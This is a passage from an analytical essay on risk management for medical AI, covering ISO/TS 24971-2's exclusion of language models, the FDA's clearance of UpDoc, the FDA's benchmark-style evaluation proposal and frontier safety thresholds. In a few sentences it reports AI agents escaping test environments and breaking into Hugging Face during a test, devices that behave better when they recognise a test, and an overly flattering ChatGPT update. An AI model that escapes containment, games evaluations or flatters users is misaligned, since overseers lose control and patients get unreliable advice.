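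The medical language model is the most borderline case in the table because its input and output are both free text. Its users are doctors and its subject is the chest, so its use is much narrower than a chatbot's. The manufacturer could collect real questions from a few hundred practices, find the common types and measure how often the answers are wrong. But the FDA notes that such a product can produce a diagnosis from a combination of inputs that never arose during development. The agency also warns that uncertainty about what a device may output can make it hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use. The error estimates would therefore be good for common questions but poor for unusual ones, which doctors are most likely to want help with.

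The general assistant lacks even these limits. Weissman and colleagues found that written instructions did not reliably keep general models from giving device-like advice in emergencies, and a chatbot's developer cannot count on a doctor to catch a bad answer. The entry for whether the hazard responds to controls is "partly" because most of the response comes from users, who rephrase refused questions and tell others what worked. The agent differs from the assistant mainly in this column, because it can look for a way around a control without a user's help.

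An agent with fewer tools would belong higher in the table. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) mentions a pilot in Utah in which Doctronic's AI refills prescriptions autonomously. If such an agent could only renew an existing prescription or refer the patient to a doctor, an analyst could list its hazards much as they would for a model with two labels. It might renew a drug that the patient should stop taking, or refer so many patients that doctors stop reading the referrals. These mistakes would be more dangerous than a wrong label on a screen because they would take effect without a doctor's approval, but they would not be harder to foresee.

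### The line that ISO drew

In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, and this exclusion is the clearest official marker of where the established guidance ends. ISO 14971 itself has no such exclusion, so a company that puts a language model in a medical device can still follow the standard, but without the specification's guidance.

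For the devices it covers, the specification follows ISO 14971 in order, adding advice on machine learning to each part but no new steps. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF, an organisation that tests and certifies products, calls a 15-row table of hazards the most practically valuable part of the specification. The rows cover hazards such as poor data, bias, overfitting and users who trust the device too much. Each row traces a hazard through a foreseeable sequence of events to a hazardous situation and a harm, and suggests possible controls. A separate catalogue of questions helps manufacturers find hazards that the table lacks, and comes with a warning against treating it as a checklist.

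Overfitting is one hazard that suits this treatment. It happens when a model fits its training data too closely and performs poorly on new data. ISO explains that a large gap between the error rates on training data and separate test data reveals overfitting. If a classifier gets 2% of its training X-rays wrong and 15% of its test X-rays, the manufacturer knows there is a problem and can measure whether a remedy works.

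The specification also has a six-level scale of autonomy, which according to NSF runs from "manual support" at level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at level 5. The guidance therefore covers, at least in principle, a device that acts alone and keeps changing. Autonomy is not the reason for its exclusions, since it excludes a language model that can only tell a doctor "refer" or "no suspected cancer".

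For devices that change after release, NSF reads the specification as requiring a plan that states what will trigger retraining, how often staff will check for declining performance, and when they will return to an earlier version. The committee rarely gives numbers, though. It tells manufacturers to watch for declining performance but leaves them to decide how much decline is too much, which is the hardest part of the work on a retrained classifier.

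There seems to be no public explanation for the exclusion. Neither ISO's summary of the specification nor the introduction to the final draft gives one. The committee knew of the technology, because drafts from August 2025 and February 2026 both name generative AI among the techniques now in use. An earlier description of the project, which Genorma lists under a January 2024 draft, refers to machine-learning devices in general.

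The best available clue is NSF's observation that the guidance fits models with bounded outputs, a definable ground truth, testable acceptance criteria, and limited input variety. The locked classifier has all four. It can give only a few results, a biopsy can show whether the patient had cancer, the manufacturer can require it to find 95% of tumours, and chest X-rays look much alike. The free-text assistant can reply with any paragraph to any question, and two good doctors may disagree about which reply is best. A committee that had written its advice with classifiers in mind could reasonably have decided that it would not work for such a product.

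### Technology or breadth of use

NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" and argues that a strict reading is self-contradictory, because language models are machine-learning models trained on data and so meet the specification's own definitions. But the committee could define a large class of devices and then exclude some of them without contradicting itself. NSF is right that the boundary is unclear for classifiers built on foundation models, language models restricted to a few outputs, and tools that use generative AI to remove noise from medical images. The manufacturer of such a device has to decide whether the exclusion applies and justify the decision in its risk management file.

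Whether the method works seems to depend on how broadly a system is used rather than on its underlying technology. The locked classifier and the foundation model with fixed labels have the same entries in the table, although they are built differently. The free-text assistant could run on the same model as the system with fixed labels, yet the two differ in four of the five columns.

Two products from the company Aidoc provide a partial check on this. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* reports that First Read, which drafts radiology reports, has the same underlying architecture as Triage, which the FDA has cleared for use with abdominal CT scans. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read as an extension of Aidoc's foundation model to this task. The FDA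 has given First Read a breakthrough designation, which can speed up a review but does not permit a company to sell the product. We would expect this difference in status if breadth of output mattered more than technology. But First Read is also newer and works on a different kind of image, so the FDA may not have finished reviewing it.

A system's breadth depends on more than the number of outputs it can produce. A noise-removal tool produces a whole image, with perhaps a million pixels, and it could erase a small tumour or draw one that is not there. Although the number of possible images is enormous, engineers can measure the tool's error by adding noise to a clean scan, running the tool and comparing the result with the original. A paragraph of advice about a cough has far fewer characters than the image has pixels, but there is no original to compare it with.

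The technology still affects how easily a system's scope can widen. If the manufacturer of the three-result assistant adds a comment box, the language model behind it can answer free-text questions the same day. An image classifier would need a different design and new training to do this. In ISO 14971's order of priority, the classifier's narrowness is close to inherently safe design, while the language model's narrowness is a protective measure that somebody has to maintain.

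ISO's line is also practical because an auditor can check whether a device contains a language model much more easily than how broad its use is. For now the line affects few manufacturers. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports an analysis of 1,430 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2025, 76% of which were in radiology. NSF believes that most machine-learning devices on the market fit the pattern the guidance was written for.

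### Whether the FDA has cleared a language model

The insulin product UpDoc is a harder test, because patients can talk to it freely but its main output is an insulin dose. Published accounts disagree about whether it counts as generative AI. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. It quoted a government spokesperson, Grace Davis Jamison, as saying that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no "generative AI-enabled device". A month earlier, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) had cited UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as proof that a narrow function using a language model could be cleared.

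FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, under the number K253281 (FDA, 2025), but it is uncertain whether UpDoc uses a language model. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* divides the cloud software into a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, and a "Clinical Service", but does not mention a language model. The evidence for one comes from the company's own announcement in June 2026.

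Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, acknowledged that UpDoc might be referring to a newer clearance not yet public. The law firms McGuireWoods and Steptoe both connected the announcement to the December letter. Innolitics also found that UpDoc had spoken publicly since 2024 about using several language models, including GPT-4. UpDoc very probably does use a language model.

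The spokesperson may still have been right. In 2024 the FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", meaning that it plays a critical role in the device's primary functions or directly enables its output. UpDoc's primary function is to work out an insulin dose, which it does with fixed rules, and patients can type in their readings instead of having a conversation. An official could reasonably decide that UpDoc doesn't meet the definition. The FDA has not said that this is its reasoning, but it would make the spokesperson's statement consistent with the clearance. MedTech Dive's own wording was broader, and it was wrong if the company has described its product accurately.

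### What keeps UpDoc within bounds

The FDA classed UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator, and its records describe several limits on what the product can do:

- Only adults with type 2 diabetes may use it, and they need a prescription.
- A doctor or other health care provider chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target for blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose.
- The software changes the dose by no more than 20% at a time unless the provider sets a different limit, and it waits between 3 and 10 days before an increase, depending on the insulin.
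- If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The company can also make certain changes without a new application, such as adding a newly approved insulin or translating the app into Spanish. The FDA requires every such change to preserve the "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the same readings must always produce the same dose.

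Software enforces most of these limits, leaving a fairly short list of ways the language model could cause harm. Innolitics argues that the main danger is now that the model extracts the wrong facts from the conversation, rather than that it invents a dose. Suppose a patient says her blood sugar is 118 and the software records 180. If her target is 80 to 130, her dose should stay the same, but the false reading would lead the software to increase it. If she takes 30 units, the default limit allows an increase to 36. That could be dangerous, but far less so than an unlimited increase. The software can also average several readings, which would reduce the effect of a single mistake.

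An analyst could check the other entries in the same way. The model might confuse a reading taken before breakfast with one taken after it, or record an injection that the patient only intended to take. The manufacturer can test the software on thousands of recorded conversations and count such errors, because each conversation has a right answer. UpDoc therefore satisfies the assumptions about bounded use and estimable risk much better than the free-text lung assistant, even though its patients can say anything. ISO's new specification would still exclude it because it uses a language model.

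The FDA publishes no figure for how often the conversation records a wrong value. The company tested its software and its cybersecurity, and showed in usability studies that patients and providers could carry out the critical tasks safely. According to the FDA summary, it did no clinical testing for the application. The FDA requires data from any new source, such as another brand of glucose sensor, to match exactly the values a patient would have entered by hand.

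Symptoms are harder to check than numbers. The lock works only if the software recognises that the patient has reported a symptom. A patient who says "I've been a bit shaky, but I skipped lunch" may be describing low blood sugar, and if the model treats the remark as small talk, the software will not lock and may even raise the dose. Patients can describe a symptom in any number of ways, so this one hazard is as open-ended as those of the free-text assistant. A manufacturer could reduce it by asking patients to tick any symptoms on a list before each new dose. This would be less convenient than just talking, but the most important safeguard would no longer depend on the language model.

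## Testing competence instead of listing hazards

UpDoc's manufacturer can list most of the ways its product might hurt a patient because fixed rules, not the language model, choose the insulin dose. A manufacturer whose model answers doctors' questions in its own words has no such list. The FDA has suggested examining products like this somewhat as medical boards examine doctors.

The suggestion comes from the FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026, on generative AI in medical devices. The agency says that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and that it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would help the FDA write future guidance. That guidance could take a long time. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019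 and the main guidance documents followed years later.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. Innolitics, whose summary quotes the paper at length, describes four levels:

- information that does not direct anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
- information that directs an action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care
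- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice about whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high, although the software only gives advice in both cases. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

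The FDA would judge how directive a function is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation would not make it less directive. It would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the agency is considering two errors in tools that tell people when to seek care: sending too few people to hospital, which delays treatment, and sending too many, which causes anxiety and unnecessary care and in time makes people stop trusting the tool.

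*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with probability and severity in ISO 14971, because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when fewer people oversee it. But oversight determines only part of the probability of harm. If the lung-cancer assistant recommends the wrong next step in one consultation in 200, then one patient in 200 gets the wrong care when the software acts alone, compared with one in 2,000 when doctors catch nine in ten of the errors. The first axis captures this tenfold difference, which belongs to P2, the probability that a hazardous situation leads to harm. Neither axis captures the assistant's error rate of one in 200, so somebody still has to measure it.

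The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid but argues that it gives manufacturers and reviewers no consistent way to place a device on either axis. It wants worked examples and fears that small differences in placement will lead to very different burdens, so that companies design for the grid's boundaries rather than for the risk. For example, a company might change "go to the emergency department" to "many people with these symptoms go to the emergency department". Covington found that the FDA had not said how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

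### The ten benchmark elements

The next step is benchmarking, in which testers put large numbers of cases to the device without involving patients. According to Innolitics, the FDA lists ten elements to choose from, depending on the device's intended use and risk:

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | How soon the device recommends urgent care as symptoms develop, and whether it reassures people too readily |
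| Safety | Staying in scope | Whether trick prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation draw it outside its job, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
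| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language, empathy, coercion, and users who trust the device too much |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Whether answers change when testers repeat, reword or reorder a question |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
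| Agents | Agent conduct | Plans that stay within limits, noticing tool errors, and asking a person before irreversible actions |

The manufacturer would set its methods and pass marks before testing the finished product. Human graders would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, and the FDA would apply the same rule to a language model that graded answers. This independence is hard to get because different models often make the same mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found, so a grader from another company may approve mistakes it would have made itself. Innolitics recommends checking such a grader against a sample of answers that people have graded.

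Innolitics also favors a common exam, because reviewers could compare scores across products. But the FDA warns that public benchmarks suffer from contamination, where a model has already seen the questions in training, and saturation, where nearly every model scores too well for the test to distinguish them. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2024, the agency's Dr. Badano warned that benchmarking also risks overfitting to particular kinds of data. Medical boards face a milder version of this problem and write new questions. A regulator could do the same and keep the questions secret, though someone would have to pay for them.

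### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Because a device can do well on benchmarks and badly in a clinic, the FDA adds what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigour and of exposure for patients. For the lung-cancer assistant they might look like this:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the assistant on the records of past patients whose diagnoses are now known.
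2. In a shadow deployment, the assistant processes today's consultations, but no doctor sees its replies.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients with a cough.
4. In clinician adjudication, experts judge how the assistant handled real cases.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow patients whose doctors use the assistant, sometimes with a randomly chosen comparison group.

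The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. In the first two approaches, nobody acts on the replies, which makes the tests safe but means they can't show how doctors respond. For example, the doctor who sent a patient with a tumour home had read only the first line of an accurate reply, which a retrospective evaluation would have marked as correct.

When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a consensus of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) also highlights this comparison. A model can match clinicians' average error rate and still pose a different risk. If 1,000 doctors each miss 2% of cases of a disease, their mistakes are partly scattered, and a second doctor often catches them. A model that misses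 2% might miss the same kind of patient at every hospital, and asking it again would not help.

### The argument from medical licensing

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the FDA describing its approach as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed." Its sources include a proposal by Patel and Blumenthal, described in RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*. They argue that nobody could evaluate every possible interaction with a generative tool before approval, and that society should treat clinical AI "as a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device".

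The argument has three premises:

1. Examiners do not test doctors on every case they will meet, and society licenses them anyway.
2. Nobody can test an open-ended device on every case either.
3. Good performance on a well-chosen sample of tasks supports a conclusion about the rest.

The first two are true, although an examination is only part of the reason people trust doctors. Doctors also train for years under supervision and can lose their licences. The FDA's model includes later checks for this reason.

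The third premise can be true in two ways. Testers can draw their cases at random from real use, and then the rule of three applies to machines as well as people. Or they can choose cases deliberately, as medical examiners do when they include rare emergencies, and rely on knowing which abilities go together in people. A student who can explain how kidney disease changes the dose of a drug will almost certainly notice that a patient cannot weigh 700 kg, so examiners don't need to test for that.

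Abilities may be correlated differently in a language model than in a person. In Weissman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 followed its instructions when asked about preventive care but not about emergencies, so an examiner who tested only preventive care would have concluded that it followed them.

A newer product shows a similar pattern. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's health product 60 written cases, varying details such as whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but in 52% of responses to emergencies it recommended too little urgency. For instance, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to seek care within a day or two. A doctor who recognised strokes so reliably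 would probably do better on the other emergencies.

The third premise may still be true, but it needs evidence of its own. A model can generalise better than a person, since it has been trained on text about far more rare diseases and does not get tired at the end of a shift. To test the premise, testers could hold back a whole category of cases, predict the device's score on them from its other scores, and compare the prediction with the actual score. If their predictions were repeatedly accurate, they would have some reason to trust the examination on categories nobody had thought to include.

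### When members of the public use the model

Testing a model on its own can also miss what happens when people use it. The best evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

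| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the comparison group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

The 60-point gap in the first column has at least two causes. The models received the full scenario when they worked alone, but in conversation they received only what people chose to type. People often left out important symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 70% of the time. The participants then had to pick it out from the other suggestions, and about half of those who had been given a relevant condition did not include one in their answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but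 one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did much better than the real people, and their results did not predict where the real people would fail. This weakens the case for using simulated patients as a cheaper benchmark. The FDA's trained actors should be more realistic, but an actor who knows the script may mention the decisive symptom more readily than someone who does not know it matters.

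The study's participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or ask more questions. The models tested are two years old, and current ones know more medicine, but knowledge was not the main obstacle because the old models already named the condition in 95% of cases. A newer model could close much of the gap by asking better questions, so the FDA's element on gathering information matters more than its element on knowledge.

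How a company builds the product can matter as much as the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool built on GPT-4o that checked clinicians' notes as they worked at 15 clinics in Nairobi and alerted them to possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the 39,849 visits judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in patient outcomes, and OpenAI, which took part, had an interest in the results. Even so, GPT-4o did help Kenyan clinicians after failing to help the British public. A score for GPT-4o alone would have predicted neither result, which supports the FDA's decision to examine the finished device.

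### More monitoring, less testing beforehand

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before release if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer could periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in inputs or performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

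Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before release measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring continues after release and can reveal failures nobody could have predicted. It adds that early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Its writer had lobbied the FDA for this exchange since 2024, but the point about the limits of a study before release is sound.

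The exchange would work less well for rarer harms. Suppose patients have 100,000 conversations a month with a device and clinicians review 500 of them at random. If 2% contain a mistake, the reviewers will see about ten a month and will soon notice if the rate doubles. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a fatal mistake, about ten patients a month will receive it, and the reviewers will have about a 5% chance of seeing any of those conversations.

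Reviewers could do better by reading every conversation that mentions chest pain or an overdose, but somebody has to decide which topics to include, which means the manufacturer is listing hazards again.

Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such exchanges before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but that in her experience it has been reluctant to make them. Quality rules for devices are another difficulty, because they require manufacturers to re-verify a device when its design changes, and a generative device's performance can drift without any distinct change.

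Companies have also resisted monitoring duties. MedTech Dive reports that in comments on an earlier FDA consultation, the industry group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules already provide robust mechanisms and that no single approach suits every AI device. By contrast, 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the American Hospital Association called for measurement after deployment because of bias, invented answers and drift. If the FDA accepted less evidence before release and then imposed only light monitoring, patients would lose some of the protection of premarket evidence without getting close monitoring in return.

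### When the supplier changes the model

A device manufacturer that rents its model from another company may not control when the model changes. The FDA asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version available for a year. The manufacturer could also run the same test cases every night to catch unannounced changes, a technical control that Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024.

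The manufacturer has to compare individual answers as well as the total score. Suppose the device gets 480 of 500 test cases right. The supplier then releases a new version that corrects 15 of the 20 mistakes and makes 15 new ones. The score is still 96%, but 15 kinds of patient who used to get good advice now get bad advice. Some answers will also differ from night to night by chance, so the manufacturer has to ask each question several times before concluding that anything has changed.

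US law already allows a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and the FDA approves them along with the device. Hogan Lovells reports that the agency wants these plans to define the ranges within which a model's parameters may shift without a new application. For a simple classifier, this could mean lowering the score at which it flags an X-ray from 0.5 to 0.4. Nobody could write a useful range for the billions of weights in a language model, because the size of a change to them may not indicate how it will affect patients. The plan would have to set limits on test results instead, so its value would depend on the quality of the tests.

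The manufacturer would also benefit from knowing more about the model. The FDA suggests a voluntary file in which the model's developer could confidentially describe its training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Manufacturers could refer to the file with permission, but would still have to prove that their own device was safe. The agency recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A small manufacturer has little power to demand it from a supplier whose other customers are mostly outside medicine.

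### What the commenters asked for

RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, with widely varying advice.

The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, objects to the word "competency" because it implies that a system has general, human-like competence. It wants the FDA to test particular tasks under a defined intended use, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. In practice, the ten elements come close to doing this. The disagreement matters most for tasks outside the test, where the Chamber's approach would allow no conclusion from the results. That is the safer reading of the evidence, but it would leave the manufacturer of an open-ended device with no basis for claiming that the device can handle most of what its users ask.

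Groups representing health care providers are more concerned about who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that these groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of the devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is persuasive for flaws in the model, which no single practice could find, but less so for problems that depend on the practice. At the 2024 advisory meeting, according to the FDA summary, a committee member asked what should happen if a device works well at some sites and poorly at others, and a speaker, Dr. Dreyer, suggested that local users might need their own duties.

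Doctors also dispute the comparison with their profession. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight. In another press release, whose headline asks people not to call AI "doctor", it distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The AMA has an obvious interest in that distinction, but lawyers have raised a related problem. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

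Lenz raises the more basic objection that the FDA does not discuss how to state what a device has to do when its outputs vary. Engineers normally derive a pass mark from such a statement, and she thinks the question of how to write it should come before any discussion of risk or testing. A tester can report that a device stayed in scope in 97% of hostile conversations, but whether that is enough depends on a requirement nobody has written and on how much remaining risk is acceptable.

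### A hazard list in another form

Many of the ten elements are hazards written as skills. "Calculation" covers a wrong dose, "calibration" covers false confidence, and "communication" covers users who trust the device too much. A committee chose the ten, so the list can have gaps like any other. For example, none of the headings concerns a device that behaves better when it recognises a test.

The elements are categories, and testers still have to write the individual cases. But testing requires less foresight than hazard analysis. To prevent bad advice to a pregnant user, an analyst has to think of pregnancy and of how the advice could go wrong, while a tester only has to include some pregnant users and recognise a bad answer. If the model recommends a harmful drug because it misread an abbreviation, testers can catch the mistake even though nobody had imagined it. With a few thousand varied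 cases, they can find causes of failure that none of them would have thought of.

The method also still needs a defined scope. Unless the manufacturer has stated what a device is meant to do, testers can't judge whether it stays in scope or choose a fair sample of tasks. Doctors' examinations have a syllabus because people broadly agree on what doctors do, and the lung-cancer assistant could have one too. A general assistant that both drafts contracts and discusses rashes would need a syllabus for nearly everything, or a separate examination for each use that seemed important enough.

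### Dangerous-capability thresholds

Developers of general models already test for a few dangerous abilities. Whereas someone examining a medical device hopes it will score well, a high score on these tests means that the company needs stronger safeguards under its frontier safety framework, which is its policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reached the "High" threshold for weapons if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI then had to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model.

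This is a hazard list with three items, and OpenAI published its rules for adding to it. The risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Under the second rule, a danger that nobody can measure cannot get onto the main list, however serious it is. OpenAI put several other dangers, including a model's ability to undermine safeguards, on a second list for further research.

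Different companies also make different lists, as the two groups at the London warfarin clinic did. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked areas in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* five months later, and the EU's Code of Practice also includes it. The two companies sell similar products, so the difference reflects their judgements about what to include more than differences between their models.

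Thresholds have an advantage over a list of scenarios because a company doesn't have to predict which questions a would-be poisoner will ask. It can measure the ability behind all of them and act at one point, when it decides whether to release the model. This fails if the harm occurs before that decision. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could attack software, although cybersecurity was already on OpenAI's list.

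## Accepting the risk that remains

No amount of listing, estimating or testing removes all the risk from a product, so somebody has to decide whether to release it anyway. ISO 14971 has a procedure for this decision, and the developers of the most capable AI models now follow similar procedures.

### Acceptance in a pump company

Top management has to write a policy for setting the company's risk acceptability criteria. The policy must account for regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected. Each device's team then turns the policy into specific criteria in its risk management plan, before it has any results.

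The team applies these criteria to each risk separately and then considers the whole device. Suppose a pump has 30 hazards, each causing 0.04 serious injuries a year, the most the manufacturer accepts from any one hazard. Each hazard meets its criterion, but together they cause 1.2 serious injuries a year. The plan therefore needs a separate criterion for the overall residual risk. Manufacturers often can't apply this criterion by adding up numbers, but they can compare the pump with others on the market or consult clinicians who did not help develop it. At both stages, manufacturers can weigh the risk against the device's medical benefit to patients.

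Once the manufacturer has accepted the overall residual risk, it has to tell users about any significant risks that remain. This disclosure differs from a safety instruction such as "Prime the tubing completely", which reduces the risk of an air embolism. Disclosing that very small bubbles can pass the sensor doesn't reduce that risk, but it lets a doctor choose another pump for a newborn with a heart defect that makes even small bubbles dangerous. Before release, the manufacturer also reviews whether it has carried out its plan.

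### How far is far enough?

EU law requires manufacturers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible". Many engineers work to a different rule, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a company can stop when the next safety measure would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth. In the earlier example, a pump with an independent bubble sensor still caused 0.02 serious injuries a year. If a second sensor prevented all of these and cost $5 million a year, each injury avoided would cost $250 million. Under ALARP, the manufacturer could leave the second sensor out. If "as far as possible" means ignoring cost, the manufacturer would have to fit it.

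Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, describe what happened when the European Commission insisted on the stricter reading. In 2010 it objected that ISO 14971 treated the two rules as equivalent, and the 2012 European edition required manufacturers to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices reported being unsure when companies should stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients to put any cost analysis in a separate document. Companies now show they have done enough by matching the state of the art, which seems to mean little more than current good practice in the industry.

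The EU's current Medical Device Regulation settles part of the dispute by defining "as far as possible" as the point at which reducing risk further would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The maker of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, doesn't have to prevent burns by lowering the power until the unit no longer cuts, because patients would lose the benefit.

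The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act borrowed the phrase but left out this definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the result unworkable and preferred the European Parliament's version, in which companies would "reasonably" judge a risk acceptable and weigh precautions against benefits. The final Act requires companies to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and omits "reasonably" from the judgement of acceptability. Even the draft assumed that some risk would remain after a company had met the Act's specific requirements. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) describes the article on risk management as a backup for that remaining risk.

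For general models, the state of the art is a poor guide to when to stop reducing risk. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments during the summer. A developer whose sandbox was as good as its competitors' would have met the state of the art but might still have failed to contain its agents.

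### What an incomplete list can justify

A decision to accept a risk needs a procedure that sets who decides, what rule they apply, what record they rely on and how the decision is later reviewed. It also needs estimates of the risk and the benefit, and a description of the people exposed.

Leaving hazards off a list can only make the risk estimate too low, so an incomplete list can justify refusing to release a product but not releasing it. Suppose a company will tolerate ten serious injuries a year from a product. If the listed hazards are expected to cause 14, the company should refuse to release it, because unlisted hazards can only raise the total. If the listed hazards are expected to cause six, the release is acceptable only if the unlisted ones cause at most four, and the company can't tell from the list whether they will.

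A pump maker can use complaints about its older pumps to estimate how much harm comes from causes that nobody listed. The developer of a new kind of agent has no such record. If the developer weighs risk against benefit instead of using a fixed limit, it may accept too much risk or too little, because its lists of hazards and benefits are both incomplete.

Most of the procedure can still work without a complete list of hazards. A company can still make a named person responsible. It can also record its reasons, so that after an accident investigators can tell whether the company missed the hazard, underestimated it or knowingly accepted it. Barrett and colleagues recommend tracking important risks even when nobody can measure them yet.

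A limit on total injuries is of little use to a company that can't estimate the total. The company could instead commit to a rule based on something it can observe. For example, it might withhold a model if hired testers get past its safeguards in under 100 hours.

Later review becomes more important, because hazards missing from the list will be discovered only once the system is in use. Reviewers need the power to reverse the decision to accept the risk. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, but a company can't take back model weights it has published for anyone to download.

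### A thousand injuries a day

The pump in the earlier example has a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury per use, so it injures about two patients in a year of 2 million uses. A general assistant with the same risk per use and a billion uses a day would injure about 1,000 people a day, or 365,000 a year. For that number to fall to two a year, the risk would have to be about 1 in 180 billion per use.

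The total number of injuries affects which precautions are reasonable, even though each user faces the same small risk as before and the benefits grow with use too. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and prevents half the injuries. Each injury avoided would cost $50 million for the pump and about $270 for the assistant. A risk that is already as low as reasonably practicable in a pump may therefore be far too high in an assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise warn that minor risks may become intolerable at a vast scale.

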